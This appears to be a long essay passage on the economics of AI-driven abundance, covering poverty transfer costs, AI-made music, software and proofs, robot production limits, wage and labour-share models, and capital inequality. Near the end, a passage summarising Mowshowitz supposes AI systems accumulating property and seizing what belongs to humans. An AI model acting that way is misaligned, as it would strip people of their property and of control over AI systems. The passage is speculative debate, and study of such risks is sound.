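Health care is the clearest real example. After adjusting for inflation, Americans spent more per person on health care in 2024 than the country produced per person in 1930. Much of the money buys treatments that didn't exist then, so cost disease can't account for all of the spending. Education fits too, because a teacher today teaches no more children in an hour than a teacher did in 1930. Housing fits less well, because much of its price in crowded cities is scarcity rent on land.

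### Need in a world that can afford to end it

The persistence of poverty challenges hopes of abundance more than the missing leisure does. Bibow notes that average world income is now higher than average income in Britain or America was when Keynes wrote. The world's output in 2023 was $107 trillion, or about $13,400 for each of its 8 billion people if shared equally. Yet about 8 per cent of them live in extreme poverty, which *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) defines as living on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices adjusted for the local cost of living.

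Governments don't know exactly how far each household falls below that line, because surveys of living standards reach at most about one person in ten thousand. If they did, they could make up the difference for about 0.08 per cent of world output. The study therefore used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extreme poor, to train a model that predicts poverty from things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. With those predictions, the cheapest set of payments that would leave only 1 per cent of each country's people below the line would cost $211 billion a year, four times the cost with perfect information.

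Extended to the whole world, the estimate is $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world output. The world spends about eight times as much on alcoholic drinks. Reaching every poor household would amount to paying everybody, which would cost about $1.1 trillion a year in the 34 countries, or around 1 per cent of world output. Raising the poverty line to the World Bank's newer standard of $3.00 a day adds 64 per cent to the cost for the 34 countries.

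People on $3.00 a day are still very poor, so these sums would not buy basic abundance. In a 2024 paper, *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?*, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated that 8.5 billion people could live at a higher standard, with decent housing, health care, schooling and electricity, on about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. The estimate assumes efficient technology and an economy that turns from luxuries to necessities, which is a very large assumption. But it suggests that physical limits are not what keeps people poor today.

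Most poor countries couldn't pay for the transfers themselves, since the cost averages 16 per cent of national output across the 34. Rich countries could pay for them with 0.47 per cent of theirs. The study reproduces a 2026 poll of nine rich countries in which 73.5 per cent of people said they would support giving 0.5 per cent of national output as aid, though their answers didn't commit them to paying. Rich countries' aid for all purposes was 0.21 per cent of world output in 2023 and has fallen sharply since.

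### Is more growth the answer?

Post-growth economists conclude that rich countries should stop aiming for more output and concentrate on sharing what they have. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons. Economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in wealthy countries is slowing anyway. They don't expect efficiency to solve the problem of resource use, because of the rebound effect. A company that makes its factory more efficient usually uses the savings to produce more. They would therefore cap total resource use and aim to produce enough for everyone rather than as much as possible.

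The usual reply is that most of the reduction in poverty has come from economic growth. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from 41 per cent in 1981 to 8 per cent in 2024, and *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* notes that such progress has historically come alongside economic growth. Foreign aid has never reduced poverty on that scale. The study also cites the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that rising above a dollar or two a day should be a milestone and not the goal. Transfers can lift people over the lowest poverty line, but a country needs a productive economy to build hospitals and pay nurses.

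The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because post-growth economists mainly object to growth in rich countries, and the growth that lifted people out of extreme poverty happened in poor ones. They still disagree about whether poor countries could keep growing if the rich countries that buy their exports stopped. The historical evidence for the reply is strong, but the forecasts support it less. Growth is slowing in many of the countries where the poorest people now live, and the cost of the transfers is projected to fall only to 0.23 per cent of today's world output by 2030. Growth at its present pace therefore won't end extreme poverty soon, although the money to end it already exists.

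### What AI would change

AI could speed up economic growth, the part of the forecast that Keynes got right. At the 4.5 per cent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, an economy would become eight times as rich in about 47 years instead of a century. AI could also weaken cost disease, which ordinary factory machines never did. In the two-sector example, machines that made nurses ten times as productive would cut the household's week from 22 hours to 4, though patients might not accept that kind of nursing.

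AI can also help find the poor, though the gains so far are modest. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* supplemented survey data from Togo with features that an AI model had extracted from satellite images, and the cost of the payments fell by 6 per cent. Even with perfect knowledge of who is poor, the payments would cost $52 billion a year in the 34 countries, and somebody would have to agree to pay for them. AI also can't increase the number of houses next to the good school.

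Keynes also took for granted that there would be work to share. He called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment", and people did go on to find new jobs. British and German workers could bargain for longer holidays because employers needed their labour. If machines could do every job as well and as cheaply, employers would have little reason to offer everyone fifteen hours of work a week. People without other income would live on payments, as pensioners do, and their standard of living would depend on who set the amount.

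## What AI has made cheap so far: digital goods against physical ones

Those payments would buy only what the machines produced, so their value depends on assumption 1, that machines can make physical goods and services as well as software. Production figures from 2025 and 2026 give mixed support for that assumption. AI has made songs, computer programs and mathematical proofs very cheap to produce. So far it has done much less to shorten the time it takes to test a medicine, build a house or connect a new factory to the electricity grid.

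### Songs, software and proofs

The streaming service Deezer (2026) reported that in April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of its uploads. The company's spokesman Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that by October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and that they made up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. At three minutes a track, one day's AI uploads at the October rate would take about six months to play.

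Few people listen to AI-generated music. AI tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, typically automated plays meant to collect royalties. If the 85 per cent figure still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is less than half of one per cent of all streams.

Poor quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell which was which. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which explains part of the gap. A service that promoted them would probably report a larger share. Some people also listen to AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data show that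 57 per cent do.

Even so, no recommendation system could find an audience for everything, because 90,000 extra songs a day don't give anyone more time to listen. Many listeners also care who made the song. In a 2025 survey, 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music altogether. Listeners already had more songs than they could ever play, but they were short of time, and perhaps of music by people they cared about. A good can therefore become abundant without people getting much more of what they valued in it.

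Software is different because most people who buy a photo editor just want it to work, so a free copy that works is nearly as good as the original. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, the developer Brandon Thomas, annoyed by cancellation fees, used AI to build free versions of seven Adobe applications. *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) reported that his project moved on to programs resembling Microsoft Office in October 2026. Another developer used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable 2009 Call of Duty game from the finished program.

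TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why old games suit AI so well. In the strictest kind of reconstruction, the new code has to compile into a file that matches the original byte for byte, so an AI agent can check its own attempts for hours without help. Many of these projects also build on five or six years of work by volunteers, with AI finishing the last part. Copying also requires an original. Adobe had already worked out what a photo editor should do, so Thomas didn't have to. These examples show that the cost of copying software is falling sharply, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of designing it.

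Machine-checked proofs are the most impressive of the three. Engineers routinely "fuzz" software, bombarding it with odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that none remain. A formal proof can, but such proofs used to take experts years, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). With a partner company, Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude turn existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical statements and prove them. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A small program checks every step, so nobody has to read them all.

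The guarantee covers only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits the programs will not crash, but they could still do the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by using tests that people had already written.

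### Rationing the AI itself

Serving one more user costs an AI company little, but users of the best models still run into limits. In the summer of 2026 the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel asked Claude to turn a paper on financial mathematics into a machine-checked proof. Claude worked nearly non-stop for three weeks and wrote more than 100,000 lines. Traytel (2026) reports in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* that the strongest model available, Claude Fable 5, kept hitting "harsh token limits", a cap on how much text it could process under the subscription. Each time, another model took over from Fable's notes.

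A bigger subscription buys more, so this is rationing by price. Some AI isn't for sale at any price. The US government temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 within days of its release. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. So even AI falls short of full post-scarcity. But the rationing is tightest for the newest models, and the price of any given level of ability has been dropping quickly from year to year.

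### Grids, patients and building sites

AI can write a program in an afternoon, but computing capacity is scarce, partly because data centres are physical objects that may wait years for a power line. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The obstacles to growth it lists include delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, and some will never be built.

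Medicine has a different bottleneck, the time it takes to test drugs in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and gave it to the first patient in a large final-stage trial on 9 September 2026. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs get worse more slowly. Better AI could help by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, which would avoid whole failed trials, but it can't shorten a year of treatment.

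Housing combines several of these delays. AI can draw plans for a house in minutes, and a robot might one day lay the bricks. But the builder still needs a plot, permission to build on it, and connections for water and power, and the concrete has to harden. An ordinary American house takes most of a year to build after the paperwork is done. Cheaper construction would help most in places where land costs little.

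### Robots in factories and homes

Better robots would speed up some of this, but few useful general-purpose robots exist yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made worldwide in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most of these robots can't do much useful work, and customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Factories made far more robotic arms, about 570,000, but their production doubles only about every eight years. Most robots in people's homes are vacuum cleaners, which made up most of the 33 million wheeled robots produced in 2025.

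Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks intelligence is what robots still lack for skilled physical work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) cites as evidence that people have done skilled work through machines for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through robots. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, a good enough AI could control it instead. Present systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

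The argument is persuasive about what robot bodies can do, but less so about what they would cost to run. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. That leaves out repairs, electricity and the AI that controls the robot. It also assumes today's wages, which could fall if millions of robots were doing the same jobs. Even if it took ten times as long, though, a robot would pay for itself in a little over a year, and companies would want as many as they could get.

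Humanoid robots would take time to build even with ample money. Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that funding is no longer a constraint. A new factory would still take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so even if today's entire worldwide supply went to humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 a year.

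Suppliers would expand. Reducers don't need the clean rooms that chip-making does, and Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase by 2030 is plausible under such pressure. They conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These are huge increases on 16,000. But billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million robots a year it would take a century to build a billion.

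Past surges in production support this caution. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, sudden demand sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. During the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make military vehicles, its output of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. There was no similar industry to convert for synthetic rubber, and production took four years to build up from almost nothing.

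### Is there enough energy?

In 2017 the economist Joshua Gans argued in *Energy fuels Star Trek economy* that a Star Trek-like future requires a new, clean and nearly free source of energy, and he thought there was a good chance that it would never come. A rough calculation suggests that the world doesn't need a new source.

An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, counting the fuel that cars, factories and power stations burn. If all 8 billion people did the same, the world would use 72 terawatts (a terawatt is a billion kilowatts), about 3.6 times the roughly 20 it uses now. Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at about 90,000 terawatts, more than a thousand times that. If solar farms averaged 10 watts per square metre of ground, supplying 72 terawatts would take 7.2 million square kilometres, a little less than the area of Australia.

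That is probably an overestimate, because electric motors and heat pumps waste much less energy than engines and boilers. Half as much, 36 terawatts, might provide a similar standard of living. Basic abundance would need even less, and by Hickel and Sullivan's estimate less than the world already uses. Data centres would add little to the global total, although they strain the grid in Northern Virginia. The 1,000 terawatt-hours they are expected to use in 2030 is an average of 0.11 terawatts.

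Generating 36 terawatts from solar panels is physically possible, but building the panels fast enough is harder. The world has recently been installing around 600 gigawatts of peak solar capacity a year. Allowing for nights and clouds, these panels deliver perhaps 15 per cent of that on average, or 0.09 terawatts. At this pace, reaching 36 terawatts would take 400 years, even if no panel ever wore out. If annual installations doubled every three years, it would take about 20.

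### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out Altman's scenario of robots building more robots, which could change all these dates. A company that doubled its machines today would soon run out of people to operate them, but robots could operate the machines as well as build them.

Binder estimates how fast this could go using input-output tables, official records of what each American industry buys from every other. The method works roughly as follows:

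1. List what each of 402 industries needs to make its product, including materials, energy and equipment.
2. Replace the human workers with robots and computer chips, and treat those as products that the industries also have to make.
3. Find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together without any of them running short.

The third step matters because the industries depend on one another. In an economy with only robots and steelworks, extra capacity in either would be useless without the other, so neither could usefully outgrow the other for long. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate for an economy of any size.

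With American production methods from 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly largely because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The doubling time determines how long a tenfold increase would take:

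| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all output goes into more machines | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Half the output goes into more machines | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| No fossil fuels, nearly all output goes into more machines | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Economy grows 4.5 per cent a year (Moll and Imas) | 16 years | 52 years |

The last row covers total output rather than physical goods, so the comparison is only approximate. The first three rows also assume that the automated economy is already running. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, with robot production reaching tens of millions a year within a few years. That is close to the upper end of Denain and Rivière's estimate from history, 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The two analyses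 differ more about what happens once the robots start to multiply than about the first few years.

Other researchers expect large gains even before that. The essay *the industrial explosion* begins with a stage in which people still do the manual work but AI tells them how. In its breakdown, AI makes each worker about twice as productive, makes organisations about three times as effective and doubles the number of manual workers, which together raise physical output about 10 times within a few years. This would be enough to reach Binder's target without any robots, but it depends heavily on the threefold gain from better management, and even a well-run building firm has to wait for permits. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss a much later stage, in which machines assemble products atom by atom, and the case for an economy that doubles every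 week. Nobody has built a factory of that kind, so weekly doubling is far more speculative than Binder's figures.

Critics of fast growth often point to mining as a constraint. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, and Binder argues that even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow the rest of the economy. But mines could still cause long delays. New ones often take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, while an economy that doubled every year would soon need twice as much copper each year as the year before. Recycling and substitutes would help, and AI might find ore faster, but a one-year doubling time would still be hard to sustain for long if opening a mine took even three years.

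Permits could also slow growth, as could voters who didn't want solar farms the size of Australia. Binder replies that a country that refused the robots would watch its rivals get rich, so some country would eventually allow them. That is a good reason to doubt that regulation could stop growth everywhere, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast in any particular democracy. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building up industry this way, in which case the places least like the Federation might automate first.

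Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks in production. Binder points out that the people who used to do those 19 could all move to the last one, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That holds if most people can learn the remaining task, but training enough people to make precision gearboxes or inspect nuclear reactors could take years.

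All of this depends on AI that can do essentially any remote job, and Binder thinks such AI could also run a robot. Binder doesn't think present systems are close, and reports trying and failing to automate the writing of such analyses. Even if that AI arrived tomorrow, Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid households for steel, machinery and builders. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

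## An economy that runs without workers: what the models predict

Once robots had built most of the new factories, people's pay would depend on whether employers still needed them. Nobody has seen a fully automated economy, so economists study it with models, small sets of equations in which they can change one thing at a time. The models mostly predict much higher output. Their predictions about wages differ, mainly because economists make different assumptions about how easily machines replace people, how fast owners build the machines and whether anything else runs short.

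### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a bus company has ten buses and ten drivers. An eleventh bus would bring in no fares because there would be no one to drive it. If all the bus companies in town bought more buses, they would compete for drivers and bid up drivers' pay. But each new self-driving bus would bring in fares without a driver.

Economists call capital and labour gross complements if accumulating capital lowers the capital share, as with the ordinary buses. They call them gross substitutes if accumulating capital raises it. A standard formula covers both cases:

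Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets the weight of capital, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. Capital and labour are gross complements when r is below 0 and gross substitutes when it is above 0. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, meaning that a fixed number of machines can always replace one worker.

If a = 1/3 and L = 1, one unit of capital gives an output of 1 whatever r is. Workers receive two-thirds of it, because competing employers pay each worker what that worker adds to output. Suppose capital then grows to 100 units. If r = −1, the capital term shrinks from 1/3 to 1/300, the sum inside the brackets is 0.67, and output is 1/0.67, or 1.49. The labour share is labour's part of the sum, 0.667 out of 0.67, or 99.5 per cent. If r = 0.5, the capital term grows to 10/3, the sum is 4, and output is 4 squared, or 16.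 The labour share is 0.667 out of 4, or about 17 per cent.

| | K = 1 | K = 100, r = −1 | K = 100, r = 0.5 | K = 100, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.49 | 16 | 34 |
| Labour share | 67% | 99.5% | 17% | 2% |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.33 | 0.007 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

With r = −1, wages rise to 2.2 times their original level, while the owners earn about 98 per cent less in total from a hundred times as many machines. With r = 0.5, the labour share collapses, but total output grows so much that wages still rise to 4 times their original level. A falling labour share therefore does not prove that workers are getting poorer.

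The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that capital and labour have so far been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a good substitute for labour in the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if production is short of labour.

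In this formula, adding machines never lowers the wage, but a change in technology can. If a country had 100 units of capital and r went from −1 to 1, its output would rise about 23-fold, from 1.49 to 34, and its wage would fall by more than half, from 1.49 to 0.67.

### The race between automation and capital

Technology would probably not change that abruptly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a gradual change that may end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task people can. It divides work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount keeps rising. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the others.

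Automation then pushes wages in two directions. It puts plentiful machines on tasks that scarce workers used to do, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds all the workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with one unit of labour and ten of capital. It assumes that tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as capital and labour are when r = −1.

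| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple as machines take over the first 70 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about three-quarters as machines take over the next 20 per cent, even though people still do the remaining tenth. So workers could gain from automation for decades and then lose most of that gain in a few years.

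More capital can prevent the fall. With 100 units of capital and 90 per cent of tasks automated, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because there would be enough machines to make the remaining human tasks very valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast machines are built relative to how fast tasks are automated. Once machines can do every task, however, adding capital no longer raises the wage, which is 1.0 whether the economy has ten units of capital or a million.

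Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2 per cent a year, much as they have in the past.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. With the paper's starting values, the final wage is about 64 per cent below the first one.
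- If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves behind many tasks that are hard to automate, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once the country has built enough capital.

AI's progress so far looks most like the burst, since AI is taking over computer work much faster than nursing or building. If so, some people could lose their jobs to AI years before the demand for other work recovered. And if robots became able to do that other work in the meantime, wages might never recover.

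A society could also reserve some jobs for people, and Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. That is a demanding condition because most people would need a job that customers or the law insisted a human should do. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the country would give up a growing part of its possible output.

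### When a machine can do every job

Under full automation, the cost of having a machine do a job limits what a person can be paid to do it. If a robot can clean a hotel room for £3, a cleaner can't charge £4 for long. Machines can also build more machines, so output can keep growing with the same number of workers or with none.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models where this leads in the long run. The model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (probably including energy production), from supplementary work, which doesn't (probably including live theatre). As computing power grows, machines eventually contribute to all bottleneck work, often alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it isn't valuable enough to justify the computing power. An actor might therefore keep working but couldn't expect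 rising pay.

The labour share then approaches zero. Restrepo bounds it by comparing the computing power of human brains with that of computers. A brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate put all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the brains' share of the total negligible. But this comparison is very rough, because a calculator needs far fewer operations than a brain to multiply two numbers. Machines could therefore take over many jobs long before they matched the brain's raw computing power.

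Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would increase the economy's output. A competitive economy that already gets the most out of its resources can't increase its output this way, so their pay outside must be at least as high.

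Korinek and Suh's workers can still lose almost two-thirds of their pay, because they can start in a partly automated economy. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power, and its people need only their own skills. Korinek and Suh's results match his for that starting point, since the wage in their table is 1.0 both with no automation and with full automation. But today's workers are somewhere in the table's middle rows, where other people's machines make their labour more valuable. If they tried to farm in a zone without AI, they would need tractors, and they would have to bid against robot owners for the steel. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation roughly triples the price of renting capital.

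Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, but expects AGI to expand the supply of some of them, including energy. Even if the proof holds, it guarantees only that workers would do no worse than they would without the machines, which may still be much worse than they do today.

A shortage of land or minerals could push wages down further. Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, which receives 10 per cent of income, to the version in which machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages then peaked after about ten years instead of rising for ever, because the shortage held back the building of machines.

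Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument from diminishing returns. Suppose AI multiplies both the effective workforce and the stock of machines by 100, but the amount of land stays the same. Wages then fall by about 37 per cent if land accounts for 10 per cent of output, and by about 75 per cent if it accounts for 30 per cent. Employers could keep paying less than people need to live on, because the machines competing for the work don't need food.

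Better technology, by contrast, raises wages. In the 10 per cent case, raising the productivity of everything by 58 per cent would cancel the fall. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, the resulting progress raises the earnings of both labour and capital. Technology that made each hour of work 3 per cent more productive every year would double wages in about 23 years, even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero. The models therefore support a fairly firm conclusion about labour's share under full automation, but not about whether workers would be richer or poorer than they are now.

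### Who would own the machines

If most income went to capital, a family's living standard would depend mainly on what it owned. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich tend to pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people bought more machines, they lowered the return on machines and raised wages, as the bus companies did when they bid for drivers. But with full automation, extra machines would not need workers, so the rich could keep accumulating them without the return falling much.

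Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. But people own different assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house near Kansas City doesn't help make robots. Company shares would gain much more value, and stakes in new AI firms that haven't yet sold shares to the public might gain the most.

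Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini might settle at "say, 0.95", even if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. The figure is illustrative and did not come from a model. A society would have a Gini of 0.95 if 5 per cent of its people shared all the income equally and the rest had none. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

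In reality people wouldn't all save the same amount, and small differences add up. If two equally rich families each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its return, the first will be about ten times as rich after 50 years. The rich can also buy into promising companies that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel report that privately held firms owned 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and own 19 per cent now. They conclude that only heavy taxes on capital could stop the gap from widening, and they expect capital to be hard to tax.

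Incomes could diverge between countries in a similar way. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour and could import machines and methods that made it more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, a large workforce would stop attracting investment. Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income to stay roughly proportional to its starting capital.

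Oil or minerals would help only a few poor countries. Natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own some of them, including about half of South Africa's. Poor countries could still get richer in absolute terms, especially if imported goods became much cheaper. But they would lose the main route that China and South Korea took out of poverty, and they would have few machines of their own to tax.

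### Two replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. That would happen only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital grew forever faster than wages. Capital can keep growing forever only if investors always find more machines worth building.

Investors need a return that covers both their impatience and the machine's loss in value. Albrecht puts impatience at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI hardware could lose about 30 per cent of its value a year, because better chips soon make old ones obsolete, so the required return is at least 33 per cent. In the r = 0.5 example, the return on an extra unit of capital starts at 33 per cent, drops to 13 per cent by the hundredth unit and never falls below 11 per cent. Investors would therefore keep building for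 ever if depreciation were slow, but would stop almost at once with Albrecht's figures. The example's units are arbitrary, but it illustrates how rapid progress in AI could slow capital accumulation.

Albrecht thinks the capital share might level off at 70 or 80 per cent. That would be far better for workers than 100 per cent. If the economy grew tenfold, a 20 per cent labour share would still mean total wages more than three times as high as a 60 per cent share of today's economy.

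Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double within two years, which implies returns above Albrecht's 33 per cent. Returns would have to stay that high for ever to bring the labour share to zero, and land or minerals would probably run short first. So Albrecht is probably right that zero is an extreme case. But inequality could become enormous long before the labour share reached zero, and a capital share of 80 per cent would leave people who own nothing in a weak position.

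In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks they left several premises unstated. People would have to stay in control of AI and remain the main owners of capital. Governments and AI systems would also have to respect private property indefinitely, even when one person owned a large part of the world or, eventually, whole galaxies.

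Mowshowitz doubts all of this. AI systems would be better investors than people, so if the law let them own property, they might end up with most of it. They could also respect one another's property while seizing what belonged to humans, as powerful groups have often done to weaker ones. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

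Property rights might survive very well if AI systems were aligned, in the sense of doing what their owners intended, because the systems would presumably protect their owners' property as police and courts do now. But those rights would be secure mainly for whoever controlled the systems. A retired nurse with shares in an AI company would rely on the people in control to keep honouring her claim, when she had no labour to withhold and perhaps little political influence. Her shares would help her only as long as the law was enforced, and they wouldn't give her any way to enforce it.

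Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if somebody else owned the galaxies. How much people have in absolute terms is the right test for basic abundance. If output were large enough, a very small tax could support everyone, as long as a government was willing and able to collect it. But the Star Trek outcome also includes fairly equal self-government, and Mowshowitz admits that great wealth tends to turn into power.

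### Rent when everything else is cheap

Money from such a tax, or from shares, would still have to buy things that machines can't make more of. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (September 2026) works out when cheap goods push up the price of land. Its model has three goods. Machines make the first, and it gets cheaper as they improve. The second is in fixed supply, like land in a city centre, and the third stands for everything else. The total rent on the fixed good is:

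rent = (b/g)(M − qX)

b and g measure people's taste for the fixed good and the third good. M is the economy's total resources, not counting the fixed good, and qX is spending on the automated good. The remainder, M − qX, goes to the third good. People in the model always spend b/g times as much on the fixed good as on the third, which gives the formula.

Let b equal g, let M be 100, and suppose that people spend 60 on the automated good. Rent is then 40. If machines cut the price to a sixth and people buy the same amount as before, their spending falls to 10 and rent rises to 90. If they respond by buying six times as much, they still spend 60, and rent stays at 40. If they bought even more than that, rent would fall. (Total spending in each case comes to more than 100 because the owners also spend the rent they collect.)

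Land rents depend on how soon people have enough of what machines make. People don't want six times as much bread, so if bread became cheap, they would probably spend some of the savings on land and push up rents. But they might well want six times as much medical care, and paying for it would leave them less to bid for land.

The model also predicts that when b equals g, the share of land a person uses is the average of their share of purchasing power apart from rent and their share of land ownership. Someone with 1 per cent of that purchasing power and no land uses 0.5 per cent of the land. Someone with the same purchasing power who owns 3 per cent of the land uses 2 per cent. Giving everyone an equal plot would reduce inequality if the landowners were also rich in other ways, but could increase it if they were farmers with little cash.

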